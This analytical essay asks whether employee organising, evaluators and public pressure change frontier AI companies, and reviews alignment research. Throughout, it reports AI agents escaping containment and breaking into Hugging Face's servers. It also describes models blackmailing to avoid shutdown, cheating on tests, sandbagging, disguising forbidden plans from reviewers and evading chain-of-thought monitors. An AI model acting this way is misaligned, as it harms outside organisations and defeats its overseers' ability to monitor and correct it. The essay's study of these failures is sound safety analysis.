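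The objection assumes that those 30 people would refuse. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many who stay have accepted the race and try only to make their own part of it as safe as possible. People who keep quiet to preserve their future influence may stay quiet until it is too late. It would help if they decided in advance what would make them object or resign, because the pressure to make an exception will be greatest just before a big launch.

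Some safety research also needs the most advanced models, which outsiders often can't study in depth. Evaluators such as METR can reduce this problem by working inside a company without joining its staff, but they still depend on the company for access. Companies also need people to adapt published methods to their systems. Critics reply that capabilities engineers could do this work if outsiders produced a good enough method. That seems plausible for a finished technique with clear instructions, but alignment researchers don't yet have one.

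### Bargaining together

Scott Alexander proposed in November 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, that employees who stay should organise. They wouldn't need a formal union, because American labour law protects "concerted activity", which can be as little as two workers acting together over their conditions of employment. A company couldn't legally fire them for belonging to the group, planning demands or striking over working conditions. Several safety issues plausibly count as working conditions, including whistleblower protection and the staffing of safety teams. So does recursive self-improvement, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs.

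Other safety demands wouldn't get this protection. Arguing that human extinction would worsen working conditions would probably fail too, because the law requires harm to the workplace beyond the harm to everyone else. Alexander thinks the law matters less than the scarcity of top researchers. The best are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and if a dozen threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate.

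AI company staff have acted together before. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported that a 2024 letter from 13 current and former employees asked for an end to agreements that bar criticism, anonymous reporting, and no retaliation. The letter only made requests, but an organised group could strike if a company refused, or insist that the company appoint by a fixed date the independent evaluators it had promised. This would even help executives who want to be careful, because others could trust their promises more if staff were ready to enforce them.

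Alexander's most ambitious idea is a deal between the staff of rival companies. He imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a type of model that is harder to monitor. In his scenario, Altman tells them that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The researchers ask their counterparts at Anthropic, who promise to strike if their own company tries it. In terms of the racing example, each side then has a reason to believe that the other will hold back.

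Alexander admits that such a deal might be only borderline legal, especially if it looked like a secret arrangement between the two chief executives. Formal unions get more exemptions from antitrust law, but they face closer scrutiny if they stray from workplace issues. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model. The plan also needs support from the people who make models more capable, because if only the safety team went on strike, capabilities work could continue with less supervision. Many of the people doing capabilities work own stock in the company or don't fear a catastrophe.

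If leading researchers are that hard to replace, they can't excuse capabilities work by saying someone else would have done it equally well. Being hard to replace also gives each of them bargaining power. Alexander's contacts recommend that anyone thinking of resigning first talk to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice, because threatening to quit may win a concession that quitting would not. Alexander urges staff to act soon, because recursive self-improvement could start making them obsolete as early as 2027.

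## What engagement has changed in the companies

AI companies often announce safety measures, many of which they would have taken without urging from worried employees, advisers or protesters. For example, a company whose software breaks into someone else's servers will fix the software. Engagement deserves credit only if the company gave up something for safety that it would otherwise have kept, such as revenue, computing power, staff or its lead over rivals. The change also has to last once it starts to hurt the business.

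That is a demanding test, since a change that requires little sacrifice can still be useful, and companies haven't had time to break a promise they made last month. But the case for engagement depends mostly on how a company will act when it has a dangerous model and a lot to gain from going ahead with it, and its behaviour when caution is easy is weak evidence of that.

### Money and a seat on the board

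In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

Accepting a grant requires no sacrifice from a company, so any sacrifice had to come from the board's later actions. OpenAI's directors had a duty to its nonprofit mission instead of to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year and voted with other directors in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman.

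OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. In March 2024 an inquiry found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The Washington Post reported that the inquiry gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

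The directors acted over alleged dishonesty, not a particular model, so this doesn't cleanly test whether a board can stop a dangerous project. But it is good evidence about who held the power. OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and many of them were waiting to sell shares. A board seat gives much less power than it does on paper if the staff side with the chief executive.

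### The promise of computing power

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power for aligning superintelligence. Keeping that promise would have left less for its products, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't train or serve a product at the same time. Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian version of a CNBC report, gives the period of the promise as four years. The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have put off using most of the computing power until 2027 and still claimed to be on track.

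Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He complained that his researchers had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. OpenAI closed the team the week Leike resigned, less than a year after announcing it. The company said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other work, and some of their work may well have continued. But OpenAI had promised a set amount of computing power for one purpose, and by Leike's account it failed to deliver that even in the first year.

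### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Companies have largely kept the easier promise, to publish frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, which is fairly good compliance for a voluntary scheme, and there are now enough frameworks for METR to publish a regular comparison of what they have in common. The promise not to develop or deploy a model is harder to keep, and each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed them.

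There is better evidence on earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of those companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but good security is also expensive and brings little publicity, so one would expect companies to neglect it.

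Anthropic went further than the Seoul text by pledging in its own framework to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version no longer commits Anthropic to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company had a reasonable argument, since a pause by one careful developer may just let a less careful one take the lead, and withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But Anthropic made the pledge when its models were far from dangerous and withdrew it as they got closer, so the pledge fails the second half of the test whatever the reason.

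On 21 March 2026, a group called StopTheRace.ai planned to gather outside company offices and ask each company to stop AI research if every other company agreed to do the same, so that none would fall behind by stopping. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed to something like this, and that Anthropic had expressed interest without committing itself. By June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post that says Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge. The protest may have helped, but the pledge doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until that condition is met.

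The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026 has similar limits. The companies promised internal controls and independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord has no legal force. It may even have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Two weeks before the signing, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

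### What employees have won

OpenAI had already backed down on the most notorious agreement barring criticism when 13 current and former employees published their letter against such agreements in June 2024. In May, Vox had reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they wouldn't sign an agreement never to disparage it. Altman apologised, and the company told former staff that it wouldn't enforce the agreements. Most of the credit therefore belongs to a journalist and to people such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been prepared to give up his equity to speak. OpenAI gave up some control over its reputation, a real loss but a small one compared with delaying a model.

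The letter had also asked that staff be able to raise concerns without retaliation. OpenAI's firing of three researchers in October 2026 casts doubt on whether its staff can. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the July break-in. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which he says OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He objects that "talking to METR was my job". Mikita Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking anything.

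OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement, in which the company also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI won't discuss the evidence. Even if the company is telling the truth, people who work with outside evaluators now have a reason to be nervous about doing so. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid.

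The effect of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to judge. Two months later, Dario Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, first because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He had signed the letter himself, so it can't have changed his mind, but it may have reassured him that his staff would accept a slowdown.

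Employees probably had more effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the release in late September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Frontier AI companies earn their money by releasing better models than their rivals, so halting the release was a large cost. But the researchers' objection may have mattered less than the risk of another public break-in by an OpenAI model.

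In November more than two dozen people told Axios that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders wanted new training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that they described unreleased models that hid how they had reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Six days later Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model.

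The employees who spoke to Axios can't have caused the delay by doing so, because Anthropic had already disclosed it. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, and Tech Trenches found the delay listed there among the risks to investors. The employees may still have affected how prominently Anthropic announced the decision.

### Reporters, critics and evaluators

Wiblin calls the record of people who hold AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it. One of his explanations is that companies are afraid of losing staff. Amodei describes the same mechanism from a company's side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much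 more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, and he names no company or practice, but the account is plausible for firms that compete for a few thousand people.

Two of the cases that 80,000 Hours credits to pressure show little evidence of lasting change. Google's staff stopped one military project in 2018, but the company has since returned to military work. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft federal bill, which has so far required only some drafting time.

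Journalists have had clearer success in getting companies to disclose information. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google admitted that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of the model's cybersecurity skills, KTVU reports. Google had said nothing for about four months, so the timing strongly suggests that the inquiry led it to disclose sooner. It might have done so later anyway, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents.

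Outside evaluators have produced the most traceable changes, because they can identify specific faults and repairs. After METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI automating research, it expected the company to revise the public version in ways the two had already discussed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

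OpenAI's safeguards had gaps too. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

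These repairs probably reduced risk a little, since companies rely on monitoring if a model is misaligned. They also took little effort. A company that finds a gap in its own monitoring has good reason to close it, and the evaluators helped by finding gaps that the company's staff had missed or hadn't yet looked for. We can't infer from these repairs how a company would respond if acting on an evaluator's finding meant a six-month delay.

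### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated from one another and from the internet. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

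Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Other companies then checked their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test run by an outside contractor. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

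Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outsiders had been testing models too late. Until recently, they mostly received a finished model shortly before release, but the agents did their damage much earlier in development. Apollo, a former nonprofit that is now a company, tests models for deception and would benefit commercially if others accepted this argument, but the argument seems right.

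### What the companies halted

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June 2026 | Danger of misuse |
| Meta | Release of Muse | April to September 2026 | Safety standards not met |
| OpenAI | Training of models close to release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Escape of its agents in July |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model reached the internet |
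| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until it has better protection against misuse | Danger of misuse |

OpenAI paused training in August and shifted resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

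OpenAI used the second pause to rebuild its training environments, cut them off from the live internet, and have teams of agents try to escape from them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including Brotli, a compression tool that a lot of web software uses. They also moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they shouldn't have been able to contact. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

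OpenAI's eleven-day pause in training frontier models looks mostly like incident response, even though it must have cost a lot of money. The company stopped because its containment had failed, and it restarted once it had made repairs, as a chemical company would after a leak. Engagement may have affected how thorough the repairs were, since METR and Redwood were already examining OpenAI's systems, but it probably wasn't why the company stopped.

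Anthropic's delay is a better candidate, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the company gave up nearly half of it. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

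The company has also transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Engineers who could have been improving the next model are among the most valuable resources an AI company can give up. But some of them will do work the company needed anyway. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and any business with that many would want more people fixing them.

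Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could check the delay, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also observes that Anthropic kept releasing products on time. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

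Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That doesn't prove the delay did no harm to the company, because the shares had fallen sharply the week before and index funds had to buy them that day. But the rise makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made a sacrifice its owners resented. The earlier delay to Mythos, which lasted about four months, probably hurt the company more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

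A third measure aims to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though alignment and security work is exempt. This voluntary wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require of every company. The gap fits the view that competition limits how cautious one company can be, even when its chief executive believes more caution is necessary.

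Whether six weeks is a lot also depends on how long alignment will take. Eli Lifland, who worked on Plan A, called the essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, which no company can manage alone. Someone who agrees with him could accept that engagement changed Anthropic's behaviour and still think the change was far too small.

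### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to admit evaluators by December, on different terms.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

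OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. METR will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Apollo will check four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect any reasoning behind such an attempt.

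| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk evaluators; no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Use of what staff say | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
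| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Both groups of evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their reports. The most important difference is the rule about staff conversations. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team regularly ignores one kind of alarm. If OpenAI won't confirm it and there is no written record, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an Anthropic engineer told METR the same thing, METR could publish the substance unless it fell into a protected category.

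Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations, but he thinks the arrangement clearly falls short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire has good motives, but an evaluator shouldn't really be a company that its subject has tried to buy.

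METR has already published an estimate, based on internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Governments and rivals now have an outside estimate of a figure that Anthropic could previously have kept private. If the estimate is right, six weeks of work, the length of the delay, now brings about as much progress of this kind as 12 weeks did a year ago.

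Companies do take a risk by admitting evaluators, who may publish a damaging finding at a bad time. But no evaluator has yet told either company to stop something valuable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that the scheme "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions about development. By early December, METR's arrangement with Anthropic was seven weeks old and OpenAI's agreements were two weeks old, so there is no evidence on whether they will last.

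### Other reasons the companies had

The break-in at Hugging Face, rather than engagement, could explain most of what happened after July, and it fits OpenAI's first pause very closely. But it can't explain earlier events, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in February or METR's first joint exercise. In that exercise, which began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). When the break-in happened, OpenAI already had a relationship with people who knew how to investigate it, and without them the only detailed account of OpenAI's failure might have been its own.

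The break-in also alarmed every company at once, but their responses differed. Anthropic gave evaluators more access than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the worst incident. That difference probably has something to do with who works at Anthropic and what they expect of it, as supporters of engagement would predict. It could also be because Anthropic markets itself to customers and job candidates as the careful company.

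David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the law already gives AI companies enough reason to take precautions. The Straits Times quotes him telling the companies that one whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face "massive product-liability exposure". Fear of liability could well explain why OpenAI strengthened its containment so quickly after its agents attacked other firms during testing. But fear of lawsuits can also keep a company quiet. Google had the same exposure and didn't disclose Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked.

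Mark Zuckerberg argues that companies will make their models behave without outside pressure, because customers don't want agents that disobey them. He says Meta delayed Muse as part of its ordinary work. He has a point about everyday misbehaviour, which customers notice. But a model that behaves well for customers and hides its faults during training would not lose Meta any sales until it was too late. He also leaves out that Muse broke into another company during the months of the delay, which gave Meta a more pressing reason to wait.

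Commercial interest also explains part of Anthropic's conduct. Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and protecting them from theft was one of the two main purposes of the delay. This matters even if Amodei's commitment to alignment is sincere. If security alone would have justified a delay of four weeks, for example, concern about alignment would account for only the other two weeks.

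Politics is a weaker explanation for the timing. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* connects the renewed calls for restraint to the Democratic victories in November, which made safety legislation more likely. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The election may have encouraged both companies to speak up and push early for their preferred rules. But OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's agreement with METR and its decision to delay the next model all came before the election.

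The case is therefore fairly strong that engagement led to the evaluators' access and their discovery of faults, and it plausibly contributed to the delays to Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model. Its record is worst on making changes last. OpenAI's board, its promise of computing power and Anthropic's pledge to pause all failed when they became a burden to the companies, and the newer measures haven't yet faced similar pressure. Anthropic has to decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI run until about the middle of March.

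## Technical alignment research: the argument and the evidence

When Anthropic decides in January whether its alignment is good enough to start training its next model, it can use only the methods and tests that researchers have produced by then. Stricter laws or more conscientious managers wouldn't add to them. The argument for putting technical alignment research first starts from that limit:

1. Neither law nor goodwill makes a powerful system safe if nobody knows how.
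2. Researchers can make useful progress before the dangerous systems exist.
3. Developers adopt the methods that work.
4. Faster capabilities or easier misuse don't cancel the gain.

### Whether anyone needs a method

Governments could avoid the danger without an alignment method by banning such systems. A permanent ban would make the first premise false, but few people propose one. MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both end once researchers could align more powerful systems, so slower research would mean a longer halt. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 36% chance of lasting 20.

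Some researchers think the work is nearly finished. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. On his figures, perfect research could reduce the risk by at most eight percentage points, which would still be a very large reduction.

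Additional research is therefore most valuable if alignment is too hard for companies to solve in their normal work, but still solvable in time. MIRI turned to policy because it had come to believe that nobody would solve alignment in time.

### Progress on today's models

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI complaining that his team was short of computing power, now works on alignment at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he says he became nervous in early 2025, when companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of the time would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down.

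Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits. Researchers give an AI system a scenario, which it uses to try to make the model being tested misbehave. In one scenario, the model is about to be shut down and can prevent this only by harming someone. A second AI system grades the transcript. Scores for Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Simple measures were often enough. For example, after Anthropic added some training examples and scenarios aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, the measured rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

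A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI encountered this problem in September 2025, when they trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden goals. After the training, the models took far fewer covert actions in tests, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested.

For example, suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If training raised the share of tests it recognised from 20% to 80%, the measured rate would fall from 8% to 2%, although the model would behave as before in real use. The actual training may well have done more than raise test recognition, but the drop in covert actions can't show how much more.

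Leike has some evidence that test recognition isn't the main explanation for Anthropic's results. His colleagues found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at spotting tests. After they removed it, the model spotted fewer tests but misbehaved less. He doesn't claim to know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

Six months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found that Claude had broken into three organisations during evaluations. So good audit scores didn't guarantee good behaviour in long tasks with little supervision. The audits still helped Anthropic find and correct faults of the kinds they were designed to detect.

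### Handing the research to AI systems

Repairing faults one by one takes researchers a lot of time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

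For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing its method. If another copy of Claude approved the agent's code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. Each agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

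The agents knew which tests counted but never saw the questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret. Agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result an agent's method closed. The agent's score was the geometric mean of these figures, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, a method that closed 64% of one gap and 1% of the other would score 8%, while an ordinary average would give 32.5%. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

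For each fault, the top-scoring method improved the model on the secret test. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the open-ended audits.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

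The comparison is biased toward the agents because the human researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. But five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips that trained the models, while eight hours of one human researcher cost $1,200.

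In an early trial on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly stronger than itself. Within about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. But Sonnet chose its method by repeatedly running the kind of audit that produced the 65%, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit.

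Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they report came from those attempts. The agents mostly cheated by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. More worryingly, a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Opus 4.8 made the final judgement about cheating, so the true number could be higher if that model shares the agents' blind spots.

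The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known, measurable faults. It provides much less evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for, or about whether the repairs would survive much more training on other tasks.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute focus on research that is harder to score. They worry that AI systems doing this research could make mistakes even when they aren't trying to sabotage it. Someone must eventually combine all the evidence and estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming. No test can confirm that estimate, and a mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices.

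People make such mistakes too, but AI mistakes may be harder to catch. Training rewards AI systems for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same errors. Ten papers might each seem to show that a new system is safe, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one paper would.

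Current models give some reason for this concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples.

Leike admits that his team spent much of 2025 on tasks that lack a clear measure of success and made little progress on them. But he thinks that many parts of alignment research can be measured, and that AI systems can compensate for poor judgement by trying many ideas and replicating the best results. Replication would catch flukes, but if every copy of the model made the same mistake, people or very different models would have to do some of the checking to catch it.

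### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Companies monitor this text because plans for forbidden actions may appear in it. Monitoring can catch misaligned behaviour even if people don't know how to prevent it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring worked less well on GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the change a "substantial decrease".

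OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, since a model may misbehave less often but hide it better when it does. But if the flagging system relied partly on the chain of thought, part of the drop in flags could be misbehaviour that the system missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and the evasions occurred mostly when OpenAI had told the model to evade.

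Astra also uses a looped transformer, the kind of design that Scott Alexander imagined researchers going on strike to prevent. Safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about its effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

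This weakens the second premise because progress in alignment can be temporary. Researchers had a useful way to monitor models, but it depended on a feature that developers were free to change. If developers replace that feature, researchers may have to redo part of their work with less time left.

### Whether results carry over to stronger systems

MIRI doubts that even very good results on today's models would show whether alignment methods will work on more powerful ones, because researchers can test the methods only on systems too weak to take over. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to choosing a colleague as dictator of a country. You might first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But he knows the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good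 behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could make a weak model believe that it had a chance to take over. But a model that can be fooled this way differs from one too clever to be fooled, so researchers would still need an untested theory of how minds change as they grow more capable. Soares had earlier predicted a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its alignment doesn't.

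joshc (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, replies that nobody has to make the whole jump at once. Suppose developers have an AI system that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a person a year. They could ask it to build a successor that can be trusted with two-year projects. Several copies of the old system could check the new one's work, or they could set it questions to which only they have the answers. The successor would then build the next system, and no generation would have to align one vastly cleverer than itself.

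The plan depends on how reliable each step is. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on good alignment, the chance of it lasting ten generations would be about 60%. joshc expects better odds because he thinks a system that mostly follows instructions will help build one that follows them more reliably. But small errors could also accumulate until a system no longer reports them.

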